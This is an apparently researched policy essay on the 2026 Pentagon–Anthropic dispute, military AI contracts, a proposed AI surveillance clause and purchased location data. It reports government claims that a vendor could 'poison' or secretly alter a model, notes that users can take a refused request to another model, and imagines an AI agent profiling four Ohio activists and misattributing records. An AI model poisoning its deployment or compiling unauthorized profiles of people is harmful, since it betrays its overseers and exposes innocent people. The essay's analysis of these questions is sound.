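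The government had also changed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way, and the government plans to appeal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

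The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

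Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do by training each version. The company's lack of a "kill switch" for installed models did not help its case, because the department would need new versions and could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Defense News reports that the majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

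The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the lack of advance notice did not matter, because Anthropic had later made its case to the department and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant something deceptive because the law lists it alongside words like "sabotage". In her view, it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give in to the secretary or "risk being designated a national security threat".

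The two courts were partly answering different questions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they disagree about why the government acted. The majority fairly points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the break came when it refused the term. Lin better explains what came next, because a department that only wanted a different supplier could have bought from one, and Anthropic had offered to help. The refusal probably ended the contract, and the publicity probably explains why the government went so much further.

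Henderson's reading of "manipulate" also seems more natural. Every company that sells AI models decides how to train them, so under the majority's reading any of them could qualify as a risk. Anthropic differed from the others because it refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear it because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November.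 Claude remains shut out of the department's supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, so other agencies may use Claude and defense contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a serious argument that does not depend on calling Anthropic a saboteur. Voters can replace a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of a software company. Military planners also need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical system. Letting vendors refuse such uses would also protect companies with very different politics. Someone who supports Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance might be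 less supportive if another vendor refused to let the military use its model to help defend an ally.

"Veto" overstates Anthropic's power. Like any supplier, it could refuse to sell on the department's terms, but the department could buy elsewhere. Once a model was installed, Anthropic could not see or block any use of it.

Anthropic argues that "lawful" covers too much. Congress wrote the main surveillance laws without today's AI in mind. For example, the government can buy records about Americans and have a model combine them. A company that accepts "any lawful use" also has to accept the department's reading of unclear laws, in classified work it will never see.

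This is a good reason for Anthropic not to sell a product for domestic surveillance, but a weaker reason to leave the rules to Anthropic. If the law is out of date, a contract with one vendor protects people only from that vendor's model. The department can avoid the limit by switching suppliers, and the vendor can drop the limit whenever it needs the money.

So each side's argument supports legislation. The Pentagon argues that Congress should decide what the military may do with AI, so it can hardly object on principle when Congress does. Anthropic argues that Congress never considered AI, and should therefore want Congress to consider it. Slotkin introduced her bill two weeks after Hegseth's formal determination.

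The administration may disagree, however. Trump wrote on February 27 that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth wrote that they belong to the commander in chief and "the American people". Neither mentioned Congress in his post. An official who objects to any outside limit on the president's choices would also object to a statute, probably more strongly, because the department cannot avoid a statute by changing vendors.

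### Whether a ban in law would have prevented the dispute

Slotkin thinks a statute could have settled the matter. If her surveillance clause had been law when the talks began, "any lawful use" would have excluded whatever the clause forbids. Anthropic could have signed the Pentagon's term and kept a limit on domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon could have accepted that limit without letting a vendor impose it. Michael's memo supports this. One of his objections was that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and a limit already in the law would not do that.

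But the clause differs from Anthropic's limit. If the clause requires facts about each person, it is stricter in most cases than Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. If it only requires officials to name a legal authority, Anthropic would have had good reason to keep asking for its own wording.

Anthropic would also have lost its say over what the words mean. A company can dispute the meaning of its own contract and, at least in principle, go to court over it, but under the clause the department's lawyers would decide. This loss is smaller than it sounds, because a company that cannot see how the department uses its model will rarely know there is anything to dispute.

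Slotkin's bill would not have settled the disagreement over autonomous weapons. It would still allow them under human supervision, and the defense secretary could waive even that condition. Anthropic objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, and legal permission would not change that. Because Hegseth was demanding permission for every lawful use, this disagreement alone could have caused the deal to fail.

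A statute would have done even less about the lack of trust. The government told Lin's court that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Lin took this to mean that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have saved the company. If so, a surveillance law would not have either. If she is right that the government mainly wanted to punish Anthropic for arguing in public, the two sides could have had the same fight over some other limit.

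Slotkin is about half right. A clear ban would have let Anthropic and the Pentagon settle the surveillance question without either backing down, but they would still have had to agree on weapons and on whether they could trust each other. But the case for putting the limit in law has grown stronger since she introduced the bill, because while the September ruling stands, a vendor that insists on its own limits risks the same treatment as Anthropic. Most companies that want military contracts will probably decide not to insist on any.

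## Commercial AI models now used by the Pentagon

Anthropic's rivals accepted some version of the Pentagon's terms, and their models now do most of the work that Claude did. Anyone in the Defense Department using GenAI.mil, its website for AI tools, can choose between Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The site opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

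GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Its three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's security grade for sensitive but unclassified information. The Department of War describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for "document-heavy" work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The site is also useful for gathering information. An official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred ChatGPT for text and Gemini for searching or "scraping certain sources", which means collecting material from websites in bulk.

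Officials give different figures for the number of GenAI.mil users. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site and that about half a million used it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About 80,000 were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported a higher number from another senior official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol's total was probably out of date, since it is almost the same as the figure in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) from early July.

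The number of people who use agents, models that carry out a task in several steps, searching and opening files without a person directing each step, is harder to determine. The department counted 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil in April and "hundreds of thousands" by May. Yet in September an official with access to the site complained, "I can't build agents." Many of the agents counted may be little more than saved instructions for a repetitive job, such as filling out travel forms.

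For its separate classified networks, the department announced agreements on May 1 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, some of which mainly supply chips or cloud computing. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers Impact Level 6 and the more restricted Level 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 is for information up to the secret level. The department plans to use the companies' technology for warfighting, intelligence and office work.

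The best-known classified use of these models is in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine intelligence and help commanders follow a battle. More than 100,000 people use it. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on September 10 that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier, and that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. He said the move of all classified work off Claude was about 90 percent complete and that he expected it to finish that month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Mazol has since said that the department will deploy the leading models on its secret and top secret networks and in special access programs, its most closely held projects.

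The office in charge of this work was renamed the Super Intelligence Office this fall, after President Trump ordered agencies to use that term for AI. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that the office's programs continue, but that its website now names only two officials and that spokespeople would not say in late November who runs Maven. An outsider would therefore have trouble finding out whom to ask about how Maven handles data about Americans.

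### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI published the surveillance terms of its agreement for classified systems in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The February 28 version allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Those authorities included the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333. The ban added almost nothing to existing law, because monitoring that follows those rules is not unconstrained. TechRadar reported that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded the wording left open "some novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance".

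After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the department, and on March 2 the company announced two new sentences for their agreement. The first bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. In the second, the department agrees that this ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it buys. The two sides had not yet formally signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it on March 3.

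The sentence about bought data seems to go further than the law, since no general federal statute stops the department from running AI on records it has bought. But the first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and the effect of those words is unclear. Without them, the ban would stop the Army from using ChatGPT to follow an American who was spying for Russia, even with a judge's order. The Pentagon is unlikely to have agreed to that, so its lawyers would look for an exception, and only this phrase could provide one. But if the phrase allows all lawful surveillance, the sentence about bought data protects nobody. A court would probably try to give that sentence some effect, because the parties added it for a reason, but OpenAI could have removed the doubt with a few more words.

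The contract protects fewer people than Slotkin's surveillance clause. It excludes a foreign student in Ohio, for example, who is neither a U.S. person nor a national. The contract also omits "profiling", which language models do well, and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow the use of Americans' messages that the government picks up while targeting foreigners.

According to The Intercept (2026), Altman announced that OpenAI would not provide its services to the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. OpenAI says that serving them would require a new agreement. This may be the strongest limit, but it does not appear in the two sentences the company published, and the May agreements list intelligence among their purposes. It is also unclear whether an Army intelligence analyst could use the system, since the Army is not an intelligence agency.

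OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes in the law would not loosen the limits. The text it has published supports this only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its 2023 date, but for surveillance it lists laws by name and adds "applicable" directives, which would ordinarily mean whatever directives apply at the time.

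All of this concerns classified systems. Most Pentagon employees would use ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, where its availability came from a 2025 partnership. OpenAI does not say on its page that the same surveillance terms apply there.

Google's agreement is looser and lets the department use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which draws on reporting by The Information, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, this wording allows domestic mass surveillance if it has such oversight and control. Tom's Hardware reported that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

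A Google spokesperson used similar wording in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), and critics there objected that such commitments are not legally binding. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. A similar protest led the company to abandon Project Maven, a drone video program, in 2018, but this time management did not give in, according to Fortune (2026).

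Much less is public about Grok and the other companies' products. The department says only that the May agreements are for "lawful operational use", and in July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that it had given Congress no further details. Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the department runs AI on bulk data about Americans or on data it buys. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

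### The June 5 memorandum

President Trump set the policy for future contracts in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects these policies to become contract requirements.

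OpenAI's arrangement is hard to reconcile with the memorandum. The company says it keeps "full control" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring software around the model. But a filter that blocks an analyst's request prevents the use of the system for that request. OpenAI could keep the filter if the government approved it, but the government would then be deciding which of the company's limits remain. The memorandum treats the rule as a matter of reliability, and units in combat do need to know that their software will work, but the rule also covers offices investigating people inside the United States.

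The memorandum bars agencies from using AI to "censor free speech" or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban therefore does not cover a lawful program that a senior official has approved. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying privacy law "at every level of command", but it creates no rights enforceable in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

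Based on the published text, EPIC's criticism is fair. Trump also called for a governance policy with reporting requirements and a classified annex, both within 90 days, which could contain stricter rules. But rules in a classified annex would do little to reassure the public, and any president could replace them.

The memorandum and Slotkin's bill take their definition of AI from the same statute. Department officials who follow the memorandum have to decide which of their systems meet that definition, and they could reuse those decisions if the bill's surveillance clause became law.

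### One request to an agent, step by step

Suppose a fictional Ohio group called Clean Wells blames an Air Force base for polluting its members' drinking water, and an analyst in the base's security office asks an AI agent to compile everything known about the organizers.

The request makes clear that she is using AI to get profiles, so on the most natural reading the surveillance clause applies as soon as the agent starts work. She needs a legal basis by then, but she doesn't yet know who the organizers are, so it is hard for her to have a basis that concerns each of them.

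The agent begins by looking for names in the group's website, local news stories and the minutes of county meetings, and settles on four people. The clause protects groups as well as individuals, so it would still apply if an official called this background research on an organization. The agent has also had to consider dozens of residents who only signed a petition or spoke at a meeting, to rule them out as organizers.

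The agent then runs the four names through every source it can reach. On GenAI.mil, that might mean the web and any files the analyst has uploaded. On a classified network, it could include intelligence reports and purchased records. If the analyst had typed each name into each database herself, the clause probably would not have applied, because a plain search is not AI. The agent may run the same searches, but a model chooses them to build a profile. The clause would make the biggest difference here, whether the records were public, bought or secret.

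One organizer is named Karen Miller, a common name in Ohio, so the agent guesses which records are hers. It attaches a bankruptcy and a brother's arrest to her name, then writes a page about each of the four organizers. By this point the department has profiled them by any definition. If the analyst sets the agent to update the pages every Monday, the department is monitoring them too. If the analyst emails the pages to the FBI, the clause does not cover the email, although the profiles may already have broken the rule.

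A sensible system would stop once it had the four names and wait for someone to enter a legal basis for profiling each person. If Miller had threatened to cut the base's fence, that would be a basis for profiling Miller, but not the other three. The base's general need for security might be enough to profile all four on the weak reading of the clause.

The clause doesn't specify who has to know the legal basis. The analyst is the obvious person, since she makes the request, but she could claim that a lawyer had approved it. Agents make this harder because their users may not have built them. A sergeant might set up an agent that profiles local groups, share it with the office and then transfer to another post. The next user would run it without knowing why the sergeant thought it was legal. The software would have no record of the basis either unless someone entered it.

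A chat history would show the request and the finished pages, but they would not prove that the department followed the clause. An investigator would also need a record of each search, the people the agent considered and dropped, and the legal basis for each person. The legal basis would need a time stamp earlier than the first search for that person, because otherwise the analyst could write it afterward. Even a complete log would prove only that the analyst had stated a basis, so someone would still have to check whether it was true.

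Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude once it was installed. OpenAI instead runs its model as a cloud service, with classifiers (programs that flag certain kinds of text) and its own engineers, who hold security clearances. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the company's limits on use.

That is an advantage over a written promise, but it would not reveal much about the Ohio request. OpenAI's classifiers might flag the words "compile everything known about the organizers". But the request might instead arrive as a series of small tasks that look like ordinary research, such as finding property records for a Karen Miller in Dayton. The classifiers cannot detect whether a judge has signed an order, and a filter strict enough to stop every such request would also stop investigators with a court order. An engineer who noticed something wrong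 could report it to the company or an inspector general, but could not lawfully describe classified work to the public.

The contracts might not cover the request. Google's term probably would not apply, because surveillance of four people is not "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's might apply if compiling a file counts as "surveillance", which its lawyers and the Pentagon's could dispute. The Act's surveillance clause would apply, because it explicitly covers profiling and sets no minimum number of people.

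### Statutes, contracts and refusals

Besides laws and contracts, a model's own refusals limit what users can do with it. Vendors create these refusals by training the model and adding filters. The three kinds of limit differ in who controls them and what happens when they fail.

| Limit | Who can change it | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surveillance clause, if enacted | Congress | Inspectors general and Congress; a court if a case reaches it | The bill sets no penalty; officials could face discipline or hearings |
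| A contract term | The vendor and the department together | The vendor, as far as it can see | The vendor can end the contract or sue |
| A model's refusal | The vendor, sometimes at the department's request | Anyone with access who tests the model | Usually nothing; the user has the answer |

Contracts are the quickest to change in either direction. OpenAI announced stronger surveillance language within three days of publishing its first version, and it could agree to weaker language just as fast, perhaps without telling anyone. If the department breaks the terms, OpenAI's remedy is to stop supplying the model. OpenAI would then lose a large customer, while the department could switch to Gemini or Grok. The organizers in Ohio would get nothing and would probably never hear about the breach.

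Unlike the other limits, refusals work before the harm occurs and don't depend on anyone finding out about it. The Pentagon has tried to keep them rare. It asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the phrase is not in the contract it signed, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). Hegseth had already said in January that the department would choose models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", NOTUS reported.

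There are good reasons to want fewer refusals. A model that will not discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. Models also cannot reliably assess whether a request has a legal basis, because they have only the information the user provides. A model may answer an analyst who claims to have a court order, even if none exists, and refuse an investigator who has one but forgets to mention it.

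The department's switch to several models further weakens refusals as a safeguard. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the choice of models as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion", but users can also put a request to Grok after Gemini has refused it. One vendor's caution therefore protects people only if the other two are equally cautious.

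A statute would cover all three models and anything the department builds itself. It is slow to change, although department lawyers could quietly reinterpret it. Checking compliance depends on people who have both access to classified systems and a reason to look, and the surveillance clause provides no logs for them to inspect. Congress could fix this by requiring an AI agent to prompt the analyst for a signed legal basis before it compiles a file on someone in the United States, and to save the answer so an inspector could check it later. The agent would not have to assess whether the basis was good.

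## Location and internet data bought from brokers

The surveillance clause would probably affect the Defense Department's use of purchased data more than its use of any other data, because so few other laws apply to purchased data. Officials use the term "commercially available information" for data about people that anyone can buy. The term covers credit histories and property records, but most of the argument is about phone location and internet traffic records.

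### How the data reaches the government

A weather app needs to know roughly where a phone is. Once the owner gives it permission, the location can leave the phone in two main ways, according to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*. A data broker may have paid the app's developer to include a small package of the broker's code, which sends the broker the phone's location, sometimes even when the app is closed. The app may also sell ad space through an automated auction, which sends potential buyers the phone's advertising ID and often its coordinates. Companies that lose the auction can keep this information, so a broker can take part just to collect it.

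An advertising ID is a string of characters that lets advertisers recognize a phone. It contains no name, but a phone that is at one house every night and at one office every weekday is usually easy to match to a person.

Larger brokers combine data from many suppliers. One of them, Gravy Analytics, said it collected billions of signals a day, and its subsidiary Venntel sold location data to federal agencies. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has investigated this market for years. In a letter to the director of national intelligence, Wyden (2024) described app developers selling data to brokers, who resold it to defense contractors, who resold it to the government. Phone owners usually know only about the app. A letter from members of Congress, included in *In Letter to DoD, Heinrich Reveals* from Senator Heinrich's office, cites 2021 press reports that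 the Pentagon was buying location data that came from Muslim prayer apps and dating apps.

Network operators keep summaries of the traffic their equipment carries. These summaries, called netflow records, show which internet address contacted which, when, and how much data moved. Operators use them to manage their networks and spot attacks, and some share them with security companies that sell access. Netflow records don't include the content of messages or web pages, but the addresses alone can reveal sensitive activity. Wyden's examples include contact with a suicide hotline and with a health service that mails abortion pills.

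Buying from a broker also avoids the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. The act lets those companies give records that contain no message content to private companies, and it does not generally stop a broker from selling the same kind of information to the Pentagon.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

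The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) described its purchases in a memo to Wyden dated January 15, 2021. It was paying another agency to buy phone location data in bulk, with American and foreign phones mixed together. The DIA then put the U.S. locations in a separate database. Analysts did not seek warrants to search it, but they needed permission from the DIA's leaders, lawyers and oversight office. They had received permission five times in two and a half years, according to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data by Buying It* (2021). The DIA appeared to be using the data mainly to investigate foreigners abroad, according to a New York Times article excerpted in infoDOCKET's *Intelligence Analysts Use U.S. Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says*.

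Five searches is a small number, and the approval process suggests that the DIA took the sensitivity of the data seriously. But five searches could still cover many people, because a single search for every phone that visited a building could return thousands of phones.

A panel advising the director of national intelligence found that the intelligence agencies as a whole were less careful. According to its report, which the government partly declassified in June 2023, the agencies were buying more and more data, including location data, but did not know how much they had, what kinds, or what they were doing with it. Baumohl (2023) notes in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* that they also had no common position on whether *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on phone location records, limited what they could buy.

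Since early 2021, Wyden had been asking the Pentagon which of its agencies bought Americans' data. In December 2023, after he placed a hold on the nominee to run the NSA, the Pentagon cleared most of the answers for release. He published them the next month. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, wrote that the agency buys netflow records, including records of communications entirely within the United States, but does not buy location data from phones "known to be used in the United States". That wording does not rule out buying location data from phones whose location the NSA has not established.

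Ronald Moultrie, then the under secretary for intelligence and security, said that other parts of the department buy location data from phones in the United States, but that none had reported buying location data from cars. Most of their names are redacted in the public version of his answer. The department's inspector general had not reviewed any of the purchases, and when Wyden asked for the legal analysis behind them, Moultrie could provide only the DIA's.

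At a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, Wyden asked the directors of the FBI and the DIA whether their agencies still buy location data, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*. FBI Director Kash Patel said that the bureau buys commercially available information and that it "has led to some valuable intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans*. The clause would not cover the FBI. The DIA does not seem to have published a newer count of its searches, so it is hard to tell whether analysts still make about two a year or many more. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, urged Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses it. The case for requiring this of the Pentagon is at least as strong, because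 its purchases are less likely to come up in a criminal trial.

### Why agencies don't get warrants

The government's legal position starts with the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a man dialed from his home phone in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In both cases the Court reasoned that the customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

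*Carpenter* made an exception for phone location records. The Court thought these records reveal far more than a list of phone numbers, and that people do not really choose to share them, because phones create them automatically and few people can manage without a phone. But the Court called its decision narrow and did not consider collection for national security. The DIA relied on that limit in its 2021 memo. It also argued that *Carpenter* concerned records about particular people, while the DIA was buying records in bulk.

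Under the second argument, the DIA could get everyone's movements for a week without a warrant, even though it would need a warrant to get one man's.

A better argument is that the Fourth Amendment restricts what the government can force people to hand over, and brokers sell their data willingly. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), when it held that a detective who bought magazines in an adult bookstore had not seized them. Moultrie made the related point that he knew of no law or court decision requiring a court order for data "equally available for purchase to foreign adversaries", companies and private individuals.

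Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compares the practice to police paying a landlord $100 for the key to a home they have no warrant to search. The comparison is imperfect because a landlord has no right to sell access to a tenant's home, while brokers say they own their data. But brokers may not have the right to sell it either. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against the broker X-Mode, treating sales of sensitive location data as unlawful without the phone owner's informed consent. Wyden said informed consent requires telling people that their data will go to government contractors for national security purposes, and that he knew of no company that did so. The order applied only to X-Mode, not to the rest of the industry or the Pentagon.

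The U.S. Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Chatrie*, on phones near a bank robbery, weakened the government's position but did not decide whether buying location data counts as a search. The Court again refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone locations. It also applied the Fourth Amendment to a request for data on every phone in an area, which makes the DIA's distinction between individuals and bulk data hard to defend. But police had forced Google to produce the records rather than buying them. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* says *Chatrie* "tells us nothing" about purchases from brokers, and Resch found no court that had squarely decided whether a purchase is a search.

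Lawyers will be able to quote Justice Kagan's opinion on either side of whether buying location data counts as a search. She writes in one passage that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which would exclude purchases, but in another that they conduct a search when they "acquire" it, which would cover them. Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent that police would now need a warrant whenever they "access any cell-phone location information from a third party". Taken literally, that includes purchases, but dissenting judges often describe rulings they dislike in the broadest terms.

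Privacy advocates rely on the Court's reasoning. Kagan wrote that people who do "the ordinary things cell-phone users do" do not thereby share private information in a way that lets companies freely pass it to the government. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it makes little sense for this protection to disappear because the government paid for the data.

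Critics of these purchases have the better argument on location data. One of the Court's reasons applies poorly to brokers, because Google's users could look up their own location history and treat it as a journal, while hardly anyone has seen a broker's file on them. But because people haven't seen these files, it is also harder to claim that they knowingly shared the information. The government's case is stronger for netflow, which resembles the dialed numbers in *Smith*, a decision the Court has not overruled. Even so, a list of every website a household visits reveals much more than a list of its phone calls.

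Even if a court held that buying location data is a search, the DIA might not need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and the warrant rule in *Chatrie* concerns officers looking for evidence of a crime. The government would argue that collecting foreign intelligence is different. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that courts will settle the matter soon, because agencies keep their purchases secret and a challenge could take years. They would prefer Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would restrict these purchases.

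### The rules the Pentagon already follows

DoD Manual 5240.01, which governs the department's intelligence staff, treats information as "publicly available" if the public can buy it. Staff may collect publicly available information about U.S. persons if they reasonably believe they need it for an authorized intelligence mission, a standard that an ordinary purchase will usually meet.

Under Section 3.2(e) of the manual, officials buying a dataset consider how much information about U.S. persons it is likely to contain, what share of the dataset that information makes up, and how sensitive it is. If these factors raise special concerns, the agency head or a delegate must approve the collection in advance and consider extra safeguards under Section 3.3(g), such as tighter limits on who can search the data or how long the agency keeps it.

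Staff can generally keep information about people in the United States for up to five years while they decide whether it meets the manual's standards for permanent retention. Their searches must relate to the mission and avoid returning more information about U.S. persons than necessary. When an analyst searches unreviewed data for information about a U.S. person, the agency's procedures must require a record of the reason.

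In May 2024, Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, added a policy framework for all the intelligence agencies. It applies to "sensitive" commercial data, which includes datasets with a substantial volume of Americans' personal information or more than a trivial amount of especially private information. Agencies must document why they need such data and where it came from, choose safeguards suited to it, and report on their holdings to the director's office. The safeguards can include requiring a written reason for searches about Americans, or hiding names until an analyst needs them.

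An agency that followed these restrictions carefully would be much less likely to misuse its data, but none of them requires a reason to suspect the people in the dataset. The agency that wants the data decides whether its need is good enough. The manual governs only intelligence work, but Moultrie wrote that parts of the department also buy data for cybersecurity and personnel vetting. The surveillance clause would cover AI used for those purposes too.

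### What the clause would change

The clause restricts only the use of AI, so the Pentagon could still buy data from brokers. The DIA could continue paying for bulk location data and keep its database of phones in the United States. Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill includes a data-broker ban.

Many searches of that database could also continue, because a plain lookup probably doesn't count as AI. An analyst could still search for every phone that was within 200 meters of a warehouse on May 3. The clause might have allowed all five searches the DIA disclosed in 2021, even without an individualized basis for anyone in the results.

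Now suppose the analyst gives the results to a language model along with property records and social media posts, and asks who owns the phones and which owners work for a missile manufacturer. The model is profiling people in the United States, so the analyst needs a legal basis. Under current law, the purchase of the data matters a great deal because it is the DIA's main reason for not getting a warrant. The phrase "regardless of the origin of the data used" would make the purchase irrelevant to whether the clause applies. It directly addresses Just Security's warning that the Pentagon could use bought data and commercial models together against Americans.

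Officials would have a weak argument under the clause if they claimed that a model tracking advertising IDs isn't tracking "individuals". The clause doesn't require the department to know anyone's name, and a model that follows a phone between its owner's home and office is following a person. Laperruque and Ringrose describe a similar claim by the immigration agency ICE, which argues that buying data tied to advertising IDs instead of phone numbers avoids Fourth Amendment problems.

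The phrase's effect depends on what legal basis the analyst needs. On the weak reading, she could cite the DIA's counterintelligence mission as the basis for each phone near the warehouse. She already needed an authorized mission to search the data, so the clause might add some paperwork but little else.

On the strong reading, she would need facts about a particular phone's owner. If an informant saw Daniel Reyes, one of the warehouse employees, hand documents to a foreign intelligence officer, she could use a model to reconstruct where Reyes had been for the past year. She could not have it search the other phones for people who move around the way Reyes does. The department could use AI to investigate someone it already suspected, but not to search other people's data for new suspects, which is where AI would help it most.

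### When a model flags a suspect

An official might argue that the model's output can itself be the individualized basis, because if the model analyzes everyone's movements and flags one phone as suspicious, that finding is specific to that phone.

A broker's data might cover the phones of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are real suspects. A model that correctly labels 99 percent of the suspects and 99 percent of everyone else would find 990 suspects and miss ten. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,000 people, which is 9,990 people.

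| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real suspects | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All phones | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 people the model flags, or about 9 percent, are real suspects. The model is very accurate, but there are so many innocent people that the 1 percent it wrongly flags far outnumber the suspects.

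A model that was right 99.9 percent of the time would do much better. It would flag 999 suspects and 999 other people, so half of its flags would be correct. But 1,000 is a high estimate of the number of suspects. If there were only 100, the original model would flag 99 of them and 9,999 other people, and about 1 percent of its flags would be correct. In practice nobody would know how many suspects there were, so an official who knew the model's accuracy in tests still couldn't tell how likely a flag was to be correct.

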